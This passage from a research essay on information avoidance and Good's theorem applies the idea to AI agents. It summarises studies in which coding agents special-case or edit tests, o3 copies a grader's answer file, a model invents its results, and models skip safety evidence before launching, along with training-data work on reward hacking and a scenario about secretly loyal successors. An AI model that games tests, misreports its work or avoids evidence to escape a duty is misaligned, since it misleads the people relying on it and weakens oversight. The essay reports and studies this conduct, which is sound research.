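Good's theorem does not apply here because it requires the later chooser to have the same goals as the earlier one. If β is 1, the earlier and later selves both abstain when the cost is 1.2, and the information does no harm. Galanis (2021) proved, for a broad class of preferences over money, that people always want more information if and only if their preferences are consistent in the following sense. When two plans differ only if some event occurs, anyone who would prefer one of them after learning of the event also prefers it beforehand. The present-biased person violates this requirement, since they prefer "never indulge" to "indulge if the cost is 1.2" until they learn that the cost is 1.2.

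A consistent expected-utility maximizer is therefore immune to this hazard. Other kinds of agents can be consistent and still avoid information, as when someone who dreads a Huntington's result refuses the test. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* gives the conditions under which a consistent agent always prefers more informative signals. But temptation requires goals to change between the plan and the act, so an AI system is exposed to it only if its goals change in that way.

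### How an AI system can be inconsistent

A language model could have present bias in the human sense. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the usual way to measure time preference, which is to offer a series of choices between rewards of different sizes at different delays. Each option's value is its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. An agent that halves the value of any delayed reward (β = 0.5), with no other discounting, prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow (10 against 7.5), but 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days (7.5 against 5). This reversal shows that its preferences are inconsistent over time. An agent that discounts every day at the same steep rate is impatient, but it makes the same choice at both distances and has no reason to hide information from itself.

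Models may not share the human pattern. The same paper notes that different functions may describe AI agents better, and *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) says that bias toward the present is well established in people but not yet fully characterized in AI assistants. A model's answers about hypothetical rewards may also reveal little about what it does during a long task.

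AI systems can be inconsistent in other ways, however. The same weights can behave differently in different contexts, so a run that writes a plan may have different priorities from the run that carries it out. Training can instill a disposition, such as making tests pass, that conflicts with the instructions a model receives in use. Operators also replace models. Suppose an agent leaves itself a note not to open a certain folder because it contains the grader's answers. If the operator then upgrades the agent to a model that is more willing to cheat, the new model can use the note to find the answers.

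### Coding agents that can see the tests

Programming tasks provide the best evidence, because they often come with tests that show an agent exactly what it must do to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two collections of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The models were told that the instructions took priority, so any model that passed the tests had cheated.

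OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained puzzles. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer, which is called special-casing, or code that redefined when two values count as equal.

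Zhong and colleagues then varied what the models could see and change. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks and prevented cheating by editing, but it did not prevent special-casing.

This fits the idea that information creates a temptation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that cannot see an absurd test will rarely pass it by accident, however willing it is to cheat. Hiding the tests therefore shows that the models needed the information to cheat, but it doesn't show that they would have been committed to honest work without it.

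*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case closer to a plan undone by information, because its tasks had honest solutions. OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers in two steps. When Thaman made the file inaccessible, o3 solved the task honestly. Across 13 models, the rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Restricting access and similar changes removed 87.7% of the shortcuts without lowering the success rate.

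These experiments also show how unstable a model's priorities can be. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts that Zhong and colleagues tried, and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape its code around the tests. Training also matters. In Thaman's comparison, DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in only 0.6% of runs, although it has the same architecture and initial training as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

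Newer models still have this problem, to varying degrees. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude models impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%, so switching between models of the same generation could change an agent's behavior considerably. Every cheat was a special case on a one-off task. No model passed a conflicting task, which a single special case cannot satisfy.

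Ghosh found that the number of preceding failures predicted cheating no better than chance, which suggests that models didn't cheat because failure wore them down. Rejection, by contrast, made Gemma more likely to open a forbidden answer key. The typical cheat came at the model's fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the model wrote the special case into its first attempt, before running any test, so seeing the test was often enough to prompt cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%.

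### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

AI agents often don't use a shortcut they have seen, even when it is a complete solution to their task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the correct solution where an agent was likely to find it, such as in a file called solution.sh in its working folder. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks through simulated apps, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.54% of attempts and used the command in 0.53%.

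This is strong evidence against the idea that any agent will exploit whatever it learns. But it isn't good evidence of self-control, because the models seem not to have noticed that the information was useful. When Engländer and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, it used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%. Among runs in which it had found the solution, the share rose from about 18% to 46%. Agents given a dedicated editing tool were less likely to use a solution they had found, apparently because they fell back on habits from training. Agents that overlook useful information now may start to exploit it as they improve.

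The experiment also covered only three models, none among the strongest of 2026. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out causes by experimenting in games, many agents did pick up leaked information. Thirteen models repeated the name of a hidden scenario in their final reports, at rates from 20% for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1, and stronger models generally did so more often. Repeating the name does not prove that an agent used it to solve the problem, but in several sessions an agent searched for and read the hidden scenario type in a data field.

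### Whose goals suffer

An agent that copies the grader's answers harms its principal, the person or organization it works for, who wanted the work done and now has a misleading score. Whether the agent also harms itself depends on its goals, as with cheating after rejection. If it only wanted to pass, it is like the contractor in the earlier example, and the hazard is to the owner. It resembles the present-biased person only if it wanted to do the task as instructed and abandoned that aim when it saw the test.

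Much of the evidence suggests that the agents were not acting against their own judgment. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. In one run, the model invented its results and described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time constraints. People rationalize too, so this evidence is not conclusive. But in Ghosh's study, one added sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1, with no measurable loss on honest tasks. Such an instruction would be unlikely to stop a person with a strong craving, so Sonnet may have treated special-casing as acceptable until told otherwise. When asked for a final report, Sonnet and the other models also admitted the special case in all 55 instances.

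Other results are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of conflicting SWE-bench tasks under strict instructions similar to those that nearly eliminated its cheating on the simpler puzzles. Either following the instructions never became one of its goals, or the urge to pass the tests outweighed that goal. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models apparently preferred flagging a task to cheating on it.

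Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling an agent, before it sees the tests, how often it cheats when it can read them, and letting it decide whether to have them hidden. An agent that only wants to pass would ask to see them, while one that wants to follow the instructions but expects to lapse would have reason to decline, for the same reason as Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer.

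The consumer in Carrillo and Mariotti's model needs ignorance because they cannot bind their later selves, whereas an operator can often bind an agent by making the tests read-only. The agent then keeps the useful information but cannot misuse it by editing the tests. File permissions cannot prevent special-casing, because an agent that can write the function can also write one that recognizes the test.

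## Not looking in order to avoid a duty

Information can also be unwelcome because it would lead someone to do their duty. A landlord who suspects that a boiler is unsafe may put off the inspection because a bad report would oblige them to pay for a new one, and they know they would do it. Unlike people who refuse a Huntington's test to protect their hopes, the landlord is saving money by leaving the tenant at risk.

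### Moral wiggle room

Economists study this behavior with a game from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player chooses between options A and B, and an anonymous second player has no say. In the basic version, A pays the chooser $6 and the other player $1, while B pays each of them $5. 74% of choosers picked B, which gave them $1 less and the other player $4 more.

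In the hidden-information version, the chooser's own payoffs stay the same, but there is an even chance that the other player's payoffs are reversed:

| Option | Chooser gets | Other player gets if interests conflict | Other player gets if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The chooser can click a button to find out for free which column applies. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click, and 86% of those took A. About 38% of all choosers therefore took A without knowing what it would do to the other player. That is more than the 26% who knowingly took it in the basic version, even without counting the selfish choices of people who clicked. Among those who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took A, although people who click are probably more generous to begin with.

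Someone who cared only about how much each player ended up with would always click to learn which option gives the better split. People who don't click must therefore care about something else, such as avoiding guilt. Suppose, as a made-up example, that knowingly taking A at the other player's expense makes a chooser feel guilt equivalent to losing $3. If they look and find a conflict, they take B for $5, since A would be worth only 6 − 3 = 3. If they find no conflict, they take A for $6. Looking is therefore worth $5.50 on average.

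If the chooser doesn't look, they get $6 from A, minus any guilt about taking the risk. Not looking is better for them if that guilt is below $0.50. But if guilt were proportional to the probability of doing harm, it would be $1.50, and the chooser would look. Not looking works as an excuse only if uncertainty reduces guilt by much more than it reduces the expected harm. Moral wiggle room is the freedom to act selfishly that uncertainty gives people who would feel bound by clear facts.

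The result has held up well. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 published studies that used the game and found that 45% of participants (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant. The rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies, and small changes in design affected it. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it.

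### Self-image and deniability

One explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, which is easier after taking $6 if they are unsure whether it harmed anyone. Good's theorem then fails because believing they caused harm in itself makes them worse off. Another explanation is that people want deniability, so that they can truthfully tell others they did not know. The theorem then fails because other people react to what the chooser has learned. Dana and colleagues left both possibilities open, concluding that many people dislike appearing unfair "either to themselves or others".

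The game's design supports the self-image explanation, because the players are anonymous and never meet. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, where not even the experimenters could link a choice to a person. Nobody could blame the choosers, so they had no practical need for deniability. They may still have acted out of a habit learned in situations where people do get blamed.

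Other experiments show that an audience matters too. Spiekermann describes one that Ockenfels and Werner ran through a German newspaper with 701 members of the public. Each had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share with someone else. When the recipient would not learn which sum it was, 7.6% of those with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which looks like an equal split of the smaller sum. When the recipient would learn the sum, 2.6% did. These people knew how much they had, so the pretense could only have been aimed at someone else. Grossman and Hua also cite work by Bartling, Engl and Weber showing that ignorance can protect a decision maker from blame.

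Much of the avoidance may have other causes. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, added a version in which the chooser's payoff went to a third person. Choosers had nothing to gain from a selfish option and needed no excuse, yet many still did not look. Comparing the two versions across four studies with 4,626 subjects, they attributed at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game to image concerns. The rest might come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a reluctance to trade one person's interests against another's. Failing to click the button is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that someone wanted not to know.

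*Objective and Subjective Compliance* (Spiekermann and Weiss, 2016) proposes another explanation that involves no self-deception. Some people think that what a norm requires of them depends on what they believe, not on what is true. Suppose an employer accepts that she owes a departing employee a bonus if he did well, but she has not seen his work. She can ask a client who is his friend and will reply only with good news, or a client who dislikes him and will reply only with bad news. If she asks only the hostile client, she may get a reason to pay less, and if he does not reply, she will probably not think she owes more. This strategy works if the norm is coarse, meaning it prescribes the same bonus over a wide range of uncertainty.

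A rule that takes effect only when the employer knows something gives her a reason not to look, whether or not she wants to think well of herself. People often give AI systems rules like this, such as an instruction to report any security flaw they find. A system that follows the wording can comply fully without searching for flaws, while one that acts on the rule's purpose, which is to get flaws reported, would search for them.

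### Whether language models look before acting

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether models would look for a problem that they might then have to deal with. The model played a professional deciding whether to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with an emergency triage assistant. It could inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a delay or cancellation earned 0.

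The 900 environments covered every combination of five professional fields, three probabilities of finding an issue, four levels of severity, five costs of inspection, and three ways of presenting the evidence. Each model ran five times in each environment. When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

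The models usually acted on what they found. When a finding called for halting the launch, o3 halted in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in about 94%, and the two Claude models in all of them. A model that skips the report may therefore launch a system it would have stopped if it had read the report, much as choosers who did not click took an option that many would have rejected.

But inspection often deducted points, so a model could decline it to protect its score even if it wanted the information. If every issue were certain to cause a failure, finding one would let the model halt and get 0 instead of losing 150 points. With a 10% chance of an issue, inspection would then be worth 15 points on average, so a model should accept a 10-point deduction for it but not a 30-point one.

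Tafveez separated the cost of looking from the duty created by knowing in a second experiment with 50 scenarios. Inspection was either free or cost 60 points. The prompt attached no duty to the findings, or required the model to address any concerns before launch, or added to that requirement a warning that it might delay or cancel the project. The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected under three of the six combinations:

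| Condition | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |
| Free, with a duty that might delay or cancel the project | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |

Cost reduced inspection in all four models. The duty reduced it slightly in Sonnet and a great deal in o3, but most of that reduction came from the accompanying warning. When Tafveez removed the warning and kept the duty, inspection rose to 96% for Sonnet and 86% for o3.

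When inspection cost 60 points, adding a duty made two of the models look more often. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33% to 47%, or 55% with the warning, and Opus's rose from 72% to 92%, or 96% with the warning. People who wanted an excuse would have looked less often. Tafveez suggests that mentioning an obligation may make the inspection seem like part of the procedure rather than optional. These rates do not represent models' behavior in general, because the 50 scenarios included some in which the models had already been reluctant to look.

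o3 remains a partial exception. Tafveez took cases in which models had skipped the evidence under an obligation and removed the obligation. This changed o3's decision in 64% of 25 cases, compared with 8% of Sonnet's 25 and none of GPT-5.5's 23. It shows that a duty can govern o3's choice, though not how often it does. o3 is also much the oldest of the four, so newer models may not share the tendency.

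### What the models' reasons are worth

Tafveez also had another language model classify the models' stated reasons. It classified none of the reasons for skipping evidence as strategic ignorance and nearly all as comparisons of costs and benefits. From this and the experiment on duties, Tafveez concluded that the models generally did not skip evidence to avoid having to act on it.

The models' stated reasons are only weak evidence for that conclusion, because they often didn't match what changed the models' decisions. Describing vague background records as a report that might exist flipped 48% to 80% of selected decisions to skip, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change. When Tafveez raised the stated probability of an issue to 70%, Sonnet mentioned it in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A model could therefore avoid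 evidence for a reason its explanation never mentions. People who skip the button are also unlikely to say that they wanted an excuse.

The prompts also encouraged explanations in terms of costs and benefits, because each one gave payoffs and a probability. The classifier counted an explanation as strategic ignorance only if it treated not knowing as useful in itself. Most of the environments gave the models no reason to see ignorance that way. At four of the five cost levels, inspection created no duty, so a model could read the report and launch anyway.

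The experiment on duties is better evidence because it measures choices, but it may separate a duty from the loss that gives people a reason to avoid it. In the game of Dana and colleagues, the duty to choose fairly deters people because it costs them $1, and a duty that cost nothing would give them little to avoid. Tafveez's prompts without the warning required the model to fix any problem but did not mention any loss from doing so. With the warning, the duty could lose the model the 100 points for a successful launch. If an issue has a 20% chance of causing a failure, launching anyway is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 points on average, so a model that looks, finds the issue and has to cancel loses those 50 points.

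A model that only maximized points could therefore refuse free evidence without any feelings about duty. Tafveez takes the importance of the warning as a sign that o3 was protecting its payoff rather than avoiding an obligation. But staying uninformed is strategic ignorance whether the aim is to protect a payoff or to avoid guilt. On that reading, o3 showed it often when the duty might cancel the project, Sonnet showed a little, and the other two showed none.

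All of this took place in a single exchange, and the prompt pointed out that evidence was available. Agents at work have to notice for themselves when they need to check something. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge, where the agent must first establish that the charge is a duplicate and that a refund is allowed. The best overall performer, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, judged 97.7% of cases correctly when it only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, but it succeeded in only 60.3% of a separate set of tasks that required it to gather the evidence and then take one action. Across the models, many failures began when an agent acted too early or gave up before it had finished investigating.

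Lin and colleagues did not test for motives, and haste or poor planning would produce the same failures. Exley and Kessler found that people's failure to look often has nothing to do with wanting an excuse, and the same may be true of agents.

### Agents that others hold responsible

No experiment has yet shown that a model avoids information to protect its self-image. Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, plans to have a language model play the original game and compare its choices with those it makes in a version where all the money goes to the decision maker. If the model looked less often when another person's money was at stake, and chose more selfishly when the payoffs were hidden, that would be evidence of moral wiggle room. Hua predicts that it will do neither, reasoning that language models have no moral self-concept. The study's registration, last updated in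 April 2026, listed it as still in development.

Hua's premise is open to question, because training can give a model lasting beliefs about its own worth and abilities that change how it behaves. Self-image could work in a model much as it does in the economists' theory, where a person acts to impress a future self who will remember the act but not the motive. An AI agent that reads a log of its earlier actions is in a similar position to that future self. But nobody has shown that any model cares what its logged actions suggest about its character.

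Deniability requires less. Spiekermann and Weiss note that the self-image model stays formally the same if the observer is another person. The agent then needs only an audience that punishes it more for ignoring a known problem than for missing an unknown one. (The audience objects to the failure to act, not to the knowledge itself, as it might with a dangerous secret.)

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fault, and fixing it costs 10. Others impose a penalty of 30 on an agent that ignores a fault it knows about, but only 4 on one that never found it. An agent that looks will fix any fault it finds, which costs 5 on average. An agent that doesn't look loses only 2 on average, so it does better. The calculation includes no guilt or pride. The agent would look only if it counted the harm from an unrepaired fault as an additional loss of more than 6.

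Tafveez's models had no such audience to think worse of them for having known, and they lost 150 points for a failed launch whether or not they had read the report. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would do if they could escape blame by not looking. In one condition of Hua's study, the model is told to assume that observers will judge its choice, but also that the judgment will have no material, reputational or future consequences. A model that took this literally would still gain no practical benefit from being able to deny that it knew.

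Training could supply the missing consequences. Suppose developers lower a coding agent's score for every bug it reports but doesn't fix, and can't count the bugs it never finds. Searching less would often earn a higher score, so training on that score could teach the agent not to search, even if it had no notion of blame. A company that runs an agent may also have its own reasons to avoid learning of a fault, and could deny the agent access to customer complaints so that neither finds out.

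Denying knowledge may be harder for an AI agent than for a person, because an operator can keep a record of every document the agent opened. But the same record would support an honest claim of ignorance, so it protects the agent unless someone asks why it never opened the relevant file. The incentive not to look disappears if the audience treats a fault the agent could easily have found as one it knew about. In the example, the penalty for missing the fault would then rise from 4 to 30, and the average loss would be 15 for not looking and 5 for looking.

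## Learning that changes the learner: misread evidence and bad examples

Some people have reason to avoid information because they might draw the wrong conclusion from it, whereas the landlord who puts off an inspection expects to understand the report. For example, a patient may learn that a blood marker has risen since the last test but is still in the normal range. If they mistake random variation for a worrying trend, they may get tests and treatment they don't need.

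*Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth 2023) uses cases like this to argue that rationality can require an agent to refuse information that is true, free and relevant. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes both that the agent will conditionalize, changing its probabilities as the probability calculus prescribes, and that it is certain of this beforehand. Someone who has never updated wrongly may still lack that certainty, for example because all their friends have committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is due to land tails after landing heads.

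### Reading a signal backwards

Suppose a hypothesis H has a probability of 0.8, and a bet pays +10 if H is true and −10 if it is false. Without further information, the bet is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average. The knower can look at a free signal that is right 90% of the time. If they read it correctly, they bet after a favorable signal and decline after an unfavorable one. A favorable signal appears when H is true and the signal is right (probability 0.72) or when H is false and the signal is wrong (0.02), so betting this way is worth 7.2 − 0.2 = 7 on average.

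A knower who reads the signal backwards bets only after an unfavorable one. An unfavorable signal appears when H is true and the signal is wrong (probability 0.08) or when H is false and the signal is right (probability 0.18), so the expected value of looking is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Skyrms's prisoner, who expects a worm in his brain to reverse his conclusions, is in this position.

Most people are less sure than the prisoner that they will go wrong. If the knower gives probability q to reading the signal backwards, looking is worth

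7(1 − q) − q = 7 − 8q

Betting without looking is worth 6, and looking is worth less than that once the risk q exceeds 1/8. A knower who puts the risk at 5% should look, because looking is then worth 6.6. At 20%, looking is worth 5.4, so they should bet without looking.

A person who misreads a signal doesn't know they have misread it, so they can't rely on looking anyway and ignoring the signal if it is likely to mislead them. Writing down a rule before looking, such as "bet if the light is green", would protect them from faulty reasoning about what green means, but not from mistaking red for green.

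Neth also considers a subtler error, reading the evidence correctly but giving it too much weight. A coin of unknown bias will be flipped twice, and Ann may see the first flip before betting on the second. If the first lands heads, she should give heads a two-thirds chance on the second, which makes a $1 bet on heads at even odds worth about 33 cents. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90% confident of heads, she will prefer a bet that wins $2 on heads but loses $10 on tails, which is really worth −$2. She should refuse to see the first flip if she thinks her chance of overreacting is above 1/7.

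### Why the argument covers any imperfect reasoner

Neth proved that every agent with some doubt about its own updating faces at least one choice like those in these examples. Suppose certain evidence supports a probability of 60% for some claim, but the agent thinks it might wrongly arrive at 70%. Suppose also that it is offered a bet that wins 35 if the claim is true and loses 65 if it is false, and that stands only if the evidence turns up. At the correct 60% the bet is worth −5, but at 70% it seems to be worth +5. An agent that updates correctly declines the bet whether or not it sees the evidence, so seeing the evidence cannot help and might lead the agent to accept a losing bet. The same construction works for any size of error and any probability of making it.

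The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is best. (A clairvoyant who departed from the evidence because she foresaw the next flip would do better than one who followed it.) Under the same assumption, an agent's doubts about whether it will update correctly can lower the value of information but never raise it. They often lower it only slightly, so an imperfect reasoner should still accept most free information.

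None of this depends on having a human brain. Neth points out that AI agents can malfunction too, and plausibly so can any physical agent. Even an agent that has never malfunctioned may be unsure whether conditionalization is the right rule, and the theorem applies to that doubt as well. An agent that declines to look at the evidence may be entirely rational and may never make the error it fears. This differs from Bostrom's biasing hazards, in which information triggers or amplifies a bias, and which he classed under irrationality and error.

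In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled how to make AI agents always defer to people. Neth notes that their model relies on the assumption that information never has negative value. But an agent that expects to misread what its overseer tells it may have a reason not to ask.

The risk of misreading also depends on who chose the information. It can be reasonable to refuse to talk to a manipulative person even if everything they say is true, because they will choose the truths their listener is most likely to misjudge.

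### Arbitrary numbers and language models

How often language models misread evidence depends partly on how the evidence is presented. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models problems in which, for example, a condition affects 10% of people and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. The correct probability that someone with a positive result has the condition is 50%. When asked for a single answer to such problems, all the models came close on average. A later pilot presented four such problems as stories, and Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, was off by about 30 percentage points on average. The pilot was tiny and its setup differed in other ways, but success on tidy problems does not guarantee that a model will update correctly on evidence elsewhere.

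Jhang also tested anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, which Bostrom illustrated with the wheel of fortune and the countries of Africa. The experiment used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. For each, Jhang chose a high anchor equal to 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor equal to the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. The model then gave its own estimate. The anchoring index compares its estimates after the two anchors:

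index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. If the true value is 120, the anchors are 180 and 80. A model that answers 130 after the high anchor and 110 after the low one has an index of 0.2.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates followed the random numbers almost completely. When Jhang asked it for five estimates with weights and averaged them, the index fell to 0.34. But the same method raised the index of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20, so a method that reduces the effect in one model can increase it in another.

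The low scores don't show that the strongest models are immune, because in preliminary tests GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers and so didn't need the hints. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) reports that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are accurate. The risk is therefore greatest when a model is unsure, which is also when it most needs evidence.

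Psychologists often blame anchoring on quick, intuitive judgment, so more reasoning might reduce it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with seven somewhat older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 management scenarios covering six human biases. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned longer, though most of the reasoning was short. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) however much it was allowed. Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the human direction. Most of the others tended to run the opposite way, so an irrelevant detail still affected the decision.

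Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions. With so few questions, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

A random number cannot improve an estimate, so any chance that it will anchor the estimate is reason enough to avoid seeing it. A language model can rarely avoid it, because the number is already in its context by the time the model could decide. The operator can leave out the number and other irrelevant text that might distract the model, but must first recognize that they are irrelevant.

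### How reading changes what a model does

In the cases so far, learning doesn't change the learner's goals, and Neth explicitly sets aside cases where it does. Bostrom's role model hazard is one such case, because the writer who reads too much trash picks up bad habits without forming any false beliefs about good prose.

Bostrom also cites the "Werther effect", named after a wave of suicides among young men that followed the publication of a novel by Goethe in 1774. Later studies linked media reports of prominent suicides to further deaths. He also describes a mindset hazard, in which information changes someone's basic attitude for the worse. For instance, knowing too much about the dark side of human affairs may make a person more cynical than they want to be. He explains that learning reshapes the brain, so people don't store information as "inert data packages".

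Something similar happens to language models in training. The training program repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual token, then adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. The same weights determine both what a model says and what it does, so an adjustment that improves its predictions of text about cheating can also affect what it does when it has a chance to cheat.

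A person can expect others to cheat without cheating themselves. A language model's expectations and behavior are more closely connected, because it acts by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. If it has learned that AI assistants tend to cheat, it is more likely to cheat when continuing a text that shows an AI assistant at work.

Marks and colleagues proposed a theory called the persona selection model in 2026. As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes it, a language model acquires many personas during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Post-training then elicits one of these personas and refines it into the assistant. On this theory, text about how AI systems behave can shape the persona that becomes the assistant.

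### Documents about cheating

In 2025, an Anthropic team tested whether reading about a behavior is enough to change how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two large sets of documents about Claude. One set described Claude as often engaging in reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms and contained no examples of a model doing it.

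The researchers trained several pretrained models further, either on the documents in which Claude cheats or on those in which it doesn't. They then gave the models tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where the hack was to play down its reported faults. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of its responses before this training, 9.1% after the documents with cheating, and 3.5% after those without. For a version of Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. Two of the smaller models each failed to shift in the expected direction after one of the sets.

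The models' private reasoning changed more than their behavior. The share of the largest model's responses that reasoned about how to maximize reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. Blatant cheating remained very rare. In a programming task where a model could overwrite the test, Haiku tried to in 0.09% of cases after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, compared with 0.02% for a baseline model.

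Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to zero or within the margin of error of zero, and only one training method left a slight increase in deceptive reasoning. Some subtler effects persisted but were much weaker, such as a greater tendency to give political answers the user would like. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reward seeking. The researchers then put them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. The models that had earlier read about Claude cheating became much more inclined to seek reward than the others. Good behavior after post-training therefore doesn't prove that the earlier reading has lost its influence.

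The documents described a fictional Claude, whereas an information hazard requires true information. But training adjusts the weights whether or not a document is true, so accurate reports of an AI system cheating could have the same effect. Bostrom's writer can also absorb bad habits without reading anything true. The quantity of text is a more serious limitation. The models were trained three times on between 92 and 150 million tokens about a single subject, although most of the change came within the first 59 million.

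### What models read about AI

Ordinary web text contains plenty about AI misbehaving, from science fiction to research papers on deceptive models. To measure the effect of such text, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models almost from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The training data differed mainly in its content about AI. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

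The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable and a misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, while the remaining scenarios tested whether the effect would spread to new ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training:

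| Reading about AI | Scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the first two models is the best evidence of a role model hazard, because it concerns text that real models are trained on. The added stories of bad behavior had a smaller effect, which did not extend to new scenarios. Perhaps the web already contained so many bad examples that more made little difference. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

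All four models then received the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on the extra bad examples also did so less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it clearly. However, adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

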